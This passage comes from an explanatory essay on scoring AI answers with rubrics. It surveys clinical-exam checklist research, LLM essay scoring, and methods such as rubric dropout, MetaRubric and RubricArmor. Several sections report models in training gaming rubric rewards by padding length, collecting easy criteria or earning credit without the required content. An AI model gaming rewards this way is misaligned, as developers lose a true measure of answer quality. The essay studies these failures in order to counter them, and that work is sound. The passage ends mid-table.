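Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, and r is the adjusted score of its prerequisite. Both are between 0 and 1 and act as rough probabilities. λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the bracketed terms are multiplied together.

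Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.3 for getting the facts right, which is a strong prerequisite for using evidence. The adjusted score for using evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40, whereas a sum would count the full 0.9.

Across tests of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 when trained with the graph and 66.4 when trained with the sum. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.9 with the graph and 66.6 with the sum. A stricter version that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than the sum, at 64.0 for Qwen and 64.1 for Llama. Lv and colleagues suggest that when the judge wrongly fails a prerequisite, strict rules discard deserved credit for everything that depends on it.

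On HealthBench questions, a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse than adding up points, so the links themselves mattered. But part of the problem was unclear wording, because writing the conditions into the criteria and adding up points as usual produced more than half of the graph's improvement.

These are mostly rubric scores, so they don't show whether the graph would prevent the decline in appropriateness. People preferred the graph-trained model's answers in 72.9% of comparisons that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric. A graph also can't supply missing criteria. In the chest pain example, B would keep its points for advice unless the graph made them depend on mentioning the ambulance.

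How criteria are averaged may matter less when a judge only compares finished answers. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared a plain weighted average with one that first averaged related criteria. One judge picked the better answer in 73.2% of pairs with the plain average and 72.6% when related criteria were averaged first. This doesn't contradict the training results, because both methods let easy criteria offset a missed critical one, and no model was learning to collect the easy points.

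### The cost of requiring every criterion

The surest way to stop easy criteria from offsetting a missed critical one is to pass an answer only if it meets every criterion, but then a good answer fails if a single criterion is misjudged. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, allowing one failed criterion raises the share of good answers that pass from about 60% to about 91%.

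When Asgari and colleagues tested a machine-written rubric, three rounds of rewording left the pass rate for correct reports at 5.6%, while allowing one failure raised it to 69.4%.

That tolerance can also let bad answers through. Another of their rubrics, which a model had revised after seeing reports marked as correct or flawed, caught all 72 flawed reports. But 24 of those reports failed only one criterion, so allowing one failure would have cut the share caught to 67%.

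Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also hides progress, as the count of completed safety steps did at one hospital in the surgical pilot. In training, a model can't learn from a set of answers that all get the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a prompt's criteria into one group, and about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards.

Several benchmarks use a rule between these extremes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, caps the score, for example at 0.60, if a solution fails a criterion marked essential. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, starts from the average score on critical criteria and subtracts up to 0.3 for failures on the others. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, reports a weighted score alongside the share of answers that meet every criterion. It gives a zero only when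 an answer fails on a core conclusion, because doing so for every failure "would equate one miss with twenty".

If the ambulance criterion is the only critical one, these rules score the two answers about chest pain very differently:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cap of 0.60 if the ambulance is missing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Only complete groups count | 0.40 | 0.30 |
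| Sum, but zero if the ambulance is missing | 0.40 | 0 |
| *PPT-Eval* rule | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pass only if every criterion is met | 0 | 0 |

Even with the cap of 0.60, B scores higher than A. To prevent that, the cap would have to be lower than the score of a bare but safe answer like A.

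## One overall judgment or many separate scores

Caps and zero rules are attempts to write a grader's priorities into a formula. Alternatively, the grader can weigh the criteria and give one overall judgment. Medical educators have compared the two approaches since the 1990s, mainly in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Candidates in an OSCE move through a series of stations and do a short task at each, such as examining an actor who plays a patient. The examiner fills in a checklist of actions, gives an overall score called a global rating, or does both.

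### Checklists and global ratings in clinical exams

In a 1998 study, Regehr tested 53 surgery residents, who had one to six years of training, on eight simulated procedures. Two surgeons graded each procedure. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

The global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next than the checklist scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the checklists scored 0.79, while the global ratings scored 0.85 on their own and 0.89 when the surgeon had filled in a checklist first. The checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in how long the residents had trained, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or more valid. The pattern was very similar when Regehr used the scores to predict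 independent evaluations of how the simulated operations turned out. Predicting these evaluations is the stronger test, because a resident can spend years in training without becoming skilled. All the graders were surgeons, and Regehr recommended global ratings only for experts.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made a broader claim that became widely accepted. The claim is plausible because an experienced doctor may need only a few questions to reach a diagnosis, and so leave more items unticked than a student who asks everything.

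Twenty years later, Wood and Pugh objected that this belief came mainly from one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists and rating scales at 27 stations, using residents in their first four years of internal medicine. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations both rose equally, and the other 13 fit neither pattern. The result shows that the title of the 1999 paper is too general, but it leaves open whether checklists underrate doctors with decades of practice, since these residents were all still learning.

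The broadest evidence comes from a 2015 systematic review by Ilgen and three colleagues, the subject of Sherbino's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*. They gathered 45 studies in which examiners had used both formats to assess health professionals in simulated tasks, and pooled the results:

| | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
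| Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The difference in agreement between examiners was negligible here, although people often choose checklists because they expect more agreement. Global ratings were more consistent across items, but this is hard to interpret. It may come partly from a halo effect, in which an examiner's general impression affects every score, so that a confident candidate gets high marks for planning, technique and communication. A checklist may also cover actions that have little to do with one another, such as washing hands and asking about allergies, in which case low consistency is not a flaw. The checklist figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only four studies.

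The two kinds of score had an average correlation of 0.76, which is high given that two examiners using the same kind of form agreed at only about 0.8. On average, the two formats ranked candidates similarly, although an examiner who fills in both forms may make the scores more alike.

The average hides large differences between exams. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist scores had poor reliability and a correlation of only 0.19 with the global ratings. Candidates' scores on a knowledge test were weakly related to the global ratings (0.27) but not clearly related to the checklist scores. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, which tested the heart ultrasound skills of 45 physicians, both formats distinguished between levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five levels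 instead of the usual yes or no, which may be why it did so well.

The choice of items also matters. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with six cases for which medical school faculty had written checklists of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked the items that help distinguish between possible diagnoses. With chest pain, for example, it helps to ask whether the pain gets worse with each breath, but usually not to ask about childhood vaccinations.

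The researchers scored 155 medical students on both the full lists and the short ones. The actors who played the patients recorded the short lists more accurately (0.84 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect). The short lists were also more internally consistent (0.92 compared with 0.80), although shortening a test usually makes it less consistent. How well the scores would generalize improved only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform the thoroughness items without thinking, so those items add variation to the scores that is unrelated to clinical reasoning. The safety disclaimers that Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to add to its medical answers are a similar case. The study's results are mostly measures of consistency, so they are weaker evidence than Regehr's comparison with how the operations turned out.

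### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Clinical exam tasks are narrow enough that a list can cover most of what matters. Essays, designs and research projects are harder to cover this way because good ones can be good in very different ways. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that no fixed set of criteria can fully capture the quality of such work, even if graders apply it without error.

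Every list of criteria is only a sample of the qualities that could count. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Eventually a student hands in an essay whose main strength is not on the list. The teacher must then either ignore that strength and give the wrong grade, or reward it and break what is in effect a promise to students that only the listed criteria will count.

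Criteria that seem distinct when written also overlap in use. After scoring the first few, a teacher may find that those scores already cover nearly everything notable about the work. The overall quality can also differ from what the separate scores suggest. Sadler describes work that teachers consider brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, and work that does well on each criterion but is mediocre overall.

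Teachers who notice such a mismatch tend to trust their overall judgment and adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. Some inexperienced graders decide on the total first and then divide the points among the categories. Either way, the scores look to students like the basis for the grade, but the teacher derived them from it. The completed rubric is then no better evidence of how the teacher graded than the Ontario nurses' ticks were of what the surgeons did. So scoring criteria separately doesn't necessarily keep a grade from resting on a general impression.

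Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. It should be impossible to find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, or work that is strong on all of them but not actually good. Teachers who grade a few dozen essays may seldom see work of the second kind. But training a model on a rubric score amounts to searching many thousands of answers for such work, so a list that works in a classroom can still fail as a reward.

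The argument has limits. Sadler developed the six observations behind it in conversations with academics and doesn't count how often the problems occur. Sadler also treats the overall judgment as closer to the truth, and partly concedes this by admitting that the notion of a "true" grade is open to question. When a teacher's impression and the total score disagree, the impression may be wrong, for example because the essay was long or written in a style the teacher likes. Universities moved toward preset criteria from the mid-1990s because overall grades seemed arbitrary and gave students little idea of the reasons for them. Sadler also exempts tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as designing a procedure that must be correct, efficient and robust. Following a user's explicit instructions is close to such a task, which fits the success of checklist training on instruction following.

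Giving students the criteria in advance creates another problem, which the education researcher Harry Torrance called "criteria compliance" in 2007. Students who know exactly what earns marks may focus on supplying it instead of learning the subject. If an essay must "consider an opposing view", a student can add a paragraph on one without letting it affect the argument. The student then learns little, and the grader has to decide whether the paragraph deserves the mark. A model in training usually doesn't see the rubric, but it can learn the same habit from the reward.

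### Whether separate scores suit models better

According to Sadler, teachers rarely go through a work once for each criterion, because it takes too long and they want to see how the whole comes together. A model can read the same essay ten times without getting tired. The evidence is mixed on whether people therefore do better with overall judgments and models with separate scores.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models score nearly 40,000 student essays from three collections. In one collection, human graders had given each essay a single overall score. In the other two, they had scored several qualities separately. The researchers tried a short prompt, which gave only the scale and the names of any separate qualities, and a long one with the full scoring guide. Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the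 human graders. Its agreement is shown here on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Essays | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, US school students | Overall quality | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS, learners of English | Three qualities | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | Six qualities | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude that models agree with people more on overall scores than on scores for separate qualities. But no essay in the study had both kinds of score from people, so the difference could equally come from the essays, the scales or the graders. Agreement also varied widely between qualities on the ELLIPSE essays alone. With the short prompt, it was 0.203 for grammar and 0.566 for cohesion, which was higher than for the overall scores under the same kind of prompt.

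The figure for grammar is low because the model's grammar scores averaged about one point below the human scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The human graders may have forgiven mistakes that didn't obscure the meaning. The prompts also left out that the writers were learning English, so the models may have held them to the standard of native speakers. The models didn't share the graders' expectations, but this doesn't show that they are bad at judging one quality at a time.

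In the same study, the correlation between an essay's length and its overall score was 0.71 for the human graders but only 0.47 for the model. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stuck to the rubric and avoided the human habit of confusing length with quality. That is possible, but students who have more to say also write more, so some of the human correlation may be justified. Errors in the model's scores would also lower its correlation with length. Splitting the grade into separate scores didn't remove the influence of length. The model's correlation was nearly the same as people's for DREsS (0.39 for the model and 0.37 for people) and higher for ELLIPSE (0.33 compared with 0.18).

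GPT-OSS-120B was among the weakest models in this comparison. Its overall scores agreed with human scores at 0.299 at best, and its separate scores at 0.100. But Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong training judge, and it matched their panel on 92% of yes/no verdicts. The tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the type of question may matter more than the number of scores. To agree with human graders on whether an essay gets 3 or 4 points out of 6, a judge has to match where that particular group sets the boundary between the two scores.

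*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It describes research in medical education in which models agreed less with people as criteria went from yes/no to finer scales. Its own study used 631 answers by German students to questions in economics and medicine. Two to five people had already scored these answers on mostly yes/no criteria. One medical task asked about a toddler's ear infection, and one criterion was whether the student named a test that would confirm the diagnosis.

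The researchers tried 523 combinations of models, prompts and tasks. They then replaced one human grader with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. With the best combination, agreement stayed the same or rose for 91 of 103 criteria, of which eight were averages of the others. This is encouraging for separate scoring, but the test was easy to pass. Picking the best of so many combinations favors the models, and where the human graders disagreed with each other, a model needed to agree with them only slightly. The human graders' agreement on whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, barely better than chance. Matching the group also doesn't show that a score is right, as Baumartz and colleagues point out.

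Kucia and colleagues cite another study, of school essays, in which people did well at overall scoring but models clearly outperformed them at scoring separate qualities. That fits the expected division of labor, but Kucia and colleagues' own results point the other way. Both the people and the models in the school essay study showed halo effects, so general impressions can affect models' scores too. None of this supports a rule that one format suits people and the other suits models.

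### One score with all the criteria in view

The main benefit of a list is that it tells the judge what to look for. Giving a single score with the whole list in view keeps that benefit and lets the judge decide how much each criterion matters. Without a list, a judge may not look for the right things. When they had no criteria, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus all passed security reports that had missed a weakness. Haiku passed 83% of them and Opus passed 75%.

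In Kucia and colleagues' study of essay scoring, all five models agreed more with people's overall scores when the prompt included the full scoring guide, which described what work at each level looks like. The full guide usually reduced agreement on separate scores. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another when a model has to score each one.

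Asgari and colleagues compared separate verdicts with a single one more directly. They had a judge use ten generated checks for faithfulness to a source. It passed only 41% of the faithful texts when all ten checks had to hold, but 75% when it read the checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, close to the 81% it passed with no criteria. The researchers explain that a judge reading the checks together doesn't let one borderline inference fail an otherwise faithful text.

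A higher pass rate for faithful texts is an improvement only if the judge still catches the unfaithful ones. A judge that largely ignored the paragraph and relied on its own impression would also pass more faithful texts, and that may have happened here, since the result is close to the one without criteria.

A shorter checklist did about as well. With only three checks, all of which had to hold, the judge passed 77.5% of the faithful texts and caught 92.5% of the unfaithful ones. With ten checks, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed 36 percentage points fewer of the faithful ones. Anyone who wants separate verdicts can avoid most of the false failures by dropping the checks that cause them.

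For the security reports, the format made almost no difference. When the judge read the criteria as a paragraph, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 95.8% to 97.9% with the handwritten criteria and stayed at 4.2% with the generated ones. A single verdict can let the judge excuse a near miss when a criterion is slightly too strict. It didn't help with the generated criteria because they required content that the correct reports plainly lacked and didn't need.

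### Choosing by purpose

Separate scores are the obvious choice for finding out what is wrong with an answer or what a student should practice. A trainee can't tell from a single low rating whether to work on getting the right ultrasound views or on interpreting them, as the researchers who tested the heart ultrasound checklist point out. But the feedback is useful only if the individual scores are reliable. Sadler observed that teachers often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the criteria, so two teachers who would both award a B could give a student quite different advice. The German graders' scores show the same pattern. Their agreement on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion was close to zero, but their agreement on the average of all the criteria for the same question was 0.653. Averaging cancels out some of the graders' individual errors. High agreement on the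 total is therefore no reason to trust the separate scores, and a developer who wants to learn from them should check the agreement on each one.

Ranking requires only that better answers score higher, so a judge that is equally harsh on everyone does not affect the result. Saving time matters more, because a quick overall rating lets graders assess more cases. For model judges, the choice between one overall judgment and separate scores seems to depend on how capable the judge is. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 pairs of answers, mostly to questions in mathematics, reasoning, programming and academic subjects, where one answer in each pair was known to be better.

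In the direct method, the judge simply scored each answer. In the structured method, it also compared the criteria two at a time and said how much more important one was than the other, and a formula turned these comparisons into weights. Suppose the judge considers accuracy three times as important as clarity and clarity twice as important as brevity. To be consistent, it should consider accuracy six times as important as brevity, which gives weights of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the method adjusts them or asks again. The researchers also combined the two scores, relying more on the structured one when the comparisons were consistent. These are the shares of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer, using scores from 1 to 10:

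| Judge | Direct score | Direct and structured combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

The weakest judge gained about seven points, while the strongest gained nothing. The researchers suggest that a capable model may already weigh several criteria when it gives one score. The gains may also come from having fewer ties, because a weighted average can take many more values than a whole number from 1 to 10. One of the paper's examples is a pair that tied under direct scoring. Combining any two noisy scores also tends to reduce the noise, and both effects would help a weak judge most.

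Pass or fail decisions depend on the level of the scores as well as their order. A judge that takes a point off everyone's grammar score would fail students who should pass. In most of the tests on the ELLIPSE essays, five essays were enough to show that a model was consistently too harsh. Graders could then add back the average difference, but five essays give only a rough estimate of it, and no fixed correction helps when a judge is too harsh on some essays and too lenient on others.

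An overall rating also needs a cut-off, and a small change in the cut-off can reverse the outcome. When Claude Sonnet rated the security reports from 1 to 5, 95.8% of the reports that had missed a weakness passed with a cut-off of 3, 58.3% with a cut-off of 4 and none with a cut-off of 5. But at 5, nearly half of the correct reports failed too. A yes/no question about whether the report names both weaknesses needs no cut-off. Medical schools often combine an overall score with separate ones. Candidates need a high enough total and must also pass a minimum number of stations, so excellent work at some stations can't make up for failing many others. An AI rubric can similarly combine a few criteria that every answer must meet with an overall judgment of the rest.

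In training, the main concern is how easily a model can raise its score without improving. If the judge sees the criteria but gives a single overall score, the model no longer earns fixed points for each easy item. This approach worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it recovered over a third of the appropriateness that the model lost when trained on a sum of separate scores. Dropping the criteria altogether is riskier, since a model trained on scores that the RLCF judge gave without a checklist got worse at following instructions.

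A single score can still reward the wrong things. If a judge is swayed by a confident tone or a claim to have followed every instruction, this can affect the whole reward instead of one criterion. A developer who rewards a model with a single score would still need separate verdicts on each criterion for a sample of answers to find out what the model is being rewarded for.

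## Ways to keep a rubric score tied to quality

A stronger training judge makes fewer mistakes. Grouped criteria and failure clauses keep some easy points from offsetting a serious fault, and the self-internalization gap helps a developer decide when to stop training. But none of these measures adds a criterion when a model in training learns a new way to score well.

### Adding criteria during training

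In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric at every training step. The model being trained and an earlier copy of it both answer each prompt. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of these answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after it removes duplicates. The judge scores the answers on these and the human-written criteria together.

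One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant remark about acids and still gets full marks. Another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers count as a merit that the rubric omits. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion for that statement would reward an error. Comparing answers shows how they differ, but the model writing the criteria still has to identify which differences are improvements.

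Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,500 everyday prompts and tested it on others, using only human-written criteria for the rubric score. They also used two rubric-free tests:

| Training reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written criteria | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
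| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs of answers | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The new criteria helped on every test, and comparing pairs of answers worked better than looking at one answer at a time. But the gain of about 8 points on AlpacaEval, which the paper emphasizes, shrinks to 2.4 after the adjustment for length. The human-written criteria alone raised the unadjusted score by 16 points but did not raise the adjusted score.

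Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Training on the rubric then pushes the model in a somewhat wrong direction, and the size of that error is at most

G × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where the w's are the weights of the m missing criteria and G measures how strongly the model's answers respond to a training update. Each missing criterion that the method supplies lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that each new criterion belongs to the true set. A criterion that rewards a false statement about limewater adds an error of its own.

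*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, a language model used search results to write a permanent set of criteria for most prompts. During training, GPT-4.1 read all the model's answers to a prompt, along with the sources the model had found, and wrote further criteria. Some rewarded new information, and others penalized bad habits, such as copying passages word for word so that the citations would match. These penalties are useful because most rubrics contain few criteria for what an answer should not do.

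To keep the list short, the researchers dropped any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and kept those on which scores varied most. But the spread of scores doesn't measure importance, so the rule removes even a vital criterion if every answer fails it.

The added criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the permanent criteria alone, and the difference grew during training. All three benchmarks use rubrics, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the reports. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark scores, so a developer still needs an outside check.

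### Checking that the answer contains what it gets credit for

Adding a criterion doesn't help if the judge gives credit for it without evidence. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for this by having GPT-5.5 delete text from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. When GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the criterion and left only general statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and left the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing the general statements did.

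The training method MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only notes that guidelines vary by region might get 0.9 for satisfying the criterion, but it should get 0 for containing the question, so its score for the criterion is 0.

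MetaRubric also changes the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to types of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model can propose clearer wording for a criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording replaces the old only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

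On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with an answer key, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% with MetaRubric and 72.4% with ordinary rubric training. But it reached 76.6% with Dr. GRPO, a variant of the usual training algorithm, without MetaRubric's changes. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO scored 13.3 and MetaRubric 13.0. Much of the improvement is therefore available without changing the rubric.

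It is also unclear which part of MetaRubric helped. Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points. Freezing the wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points to about 9.9, below the 10.6 from ordinary training. A model trained from the start on the final, revised rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric has to change along with the model's errors. But they trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Because revisions must preserve the original requirements, MetaRubric also can't add a requirement that the rubric's author forgot.

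### Hiding part of the list

*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random share of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, whenever the reward is calculated, while always keeping at least three. The selection changes at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise an answer could score higher because its criteria were easier.

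To see whether this reduced reward hacking, the researchers graded the model's answers every 20 steps with two judges, GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, with averages over steps 400 to 600:

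| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

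Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the ordinary run's peak was higher than the late average with dropout, so a developer who can tell when to stop gains more from stopping at the peak than from using dropout. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't run a second judge.

The medical gains are also less certain than they look. The researchers ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. The first run averaged 26.2, but the second averaged 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of up to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers ran each of those experiments only once.

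Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria cover much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out the whole group together, which raises that chance to 50%. The researchers report that it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points at every model size in both subjects. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, comes from comparing the second run of each method. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

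Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most made things worse, with a late average of 27.0 for the 8B medical model. The researchers suspect that this weighting put the most pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria also favors those on which answers differ most, but DR Tulu keeps adding new criteria as well.

On average, dropout rewards the same things as the full list, so it can't make up for a criterion the list lacks. It is also as likely to drop a vital criterion as any other. With 50% dropout, an answer about chest pain that never mentions an ambulance would lose nothing for the omission on about half the steps. The researchers suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they haven't tried it.

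### Attacking the list before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before a model exploits them. Yang and colleagues propose RubricArmor, a method in which one language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model repairs the rubric. The repair is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

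The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. After the attacks and repairs, they did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

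Having the attacker write an actual bad answer was important. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%. When it wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to make them bad, and nobody checked them for defects, accuracy was 72.8%.

The benefit also carried over to training, but it varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.3 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval after training with the repaired rubrics, compared with 18.2 after training with the direct ones. The more capable Qwen3-4B scored 42.4 and 41.7. Yang and colleagues treat the results adjusted for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They didn't measure hacking itself, for example by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge.

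RubricArmor can find only defects that its quality judge recognizes. If the judge can't detect that a medical claim is false, it will not confirm an attack based on that claim. The rules for accepting a repair also don't require a good answer to keep its marks, so a repair could block the bad answer by requiring something that good answers don't need. The tests on paired answers would show this problem if it happened often, but they don't ensure that any particular rubric is free of it.

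### Charging for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so some evaluators subtract points for length. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), a document about the model's safety and performance, OpenAI began adjusting its HealthBench scores this way:

Adjusted score = score − p × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters per answer, and p is the number of points deducted for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated p by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The estimate is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' use of chatbots.

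The adjustment changes the ranking on HealthBench considerably:

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

With a length penalty, GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last. The same penalty would remove most of the improvement in the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge. Its HealthBench score rose by about 10 points, but its answers grew by almost 1,400 characters, so the penalty would subtract about 8 points. This figure is only rough, because OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models.

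OpenAI still reported a length-adjusted HealthBench Professional score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Vellum, an AI software company. Setup errors can also distort such scores. OpenAI later revised the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A length penalty depends only on how much a model writes. On HealthBench, a 100-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.6 points, whether it tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance or recommends a risky test that the person doesn't need. If a developer used the penalty as a training reward, a model could gain by leaving out anything that earns fewer points than its length takes away. In the experiments that halved the length limit for medical answers, the answers became much shorter but hardly more appropriate.

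### Revising a rubric without losing its standard

Asking a language model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguity can make the rubric reject correct work. Asgari and colleagues tried this on their handwritten criteria for cloud security reports. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, and a second attempt ended at 11%. Claude had added criteria of its own, mostly that the report recommend fixes, which the task did not require.

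Self-review can also make a rubric too lenient. Claude had revised a second rubric after seeing 36 reports marked as correct or flawed. This rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and caught all the reports that left out a danger nobody had planned for. During self-review, Claude deleted this question in nearly every account as too vague. The rubric then caught only 25% of those reports in one series of revisions and 8% in another.

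Having the model test its own rubric didn't reveal the problem, because its sample reports reflected the same mistaken standard. In another experiment, Claude wrote sample reports with the verdicts they should receive, and a judge using Claude's rubric agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts. Yet the rubric passed only 5.6% of the reports that were correct. One revision based on the 36 marked reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to between 81% and 83%.

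To find out which criteria do useful work, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the criteria it failed. If the report was flawed, each criterion gets a share of the credit for catching it. If the report was correct, each gets a share of the blame. Here is how that would work for five answers about the child with a cold, using a rubric that fails an answer if it misses any criterion:

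| Answer | Criteria it fails | Result |
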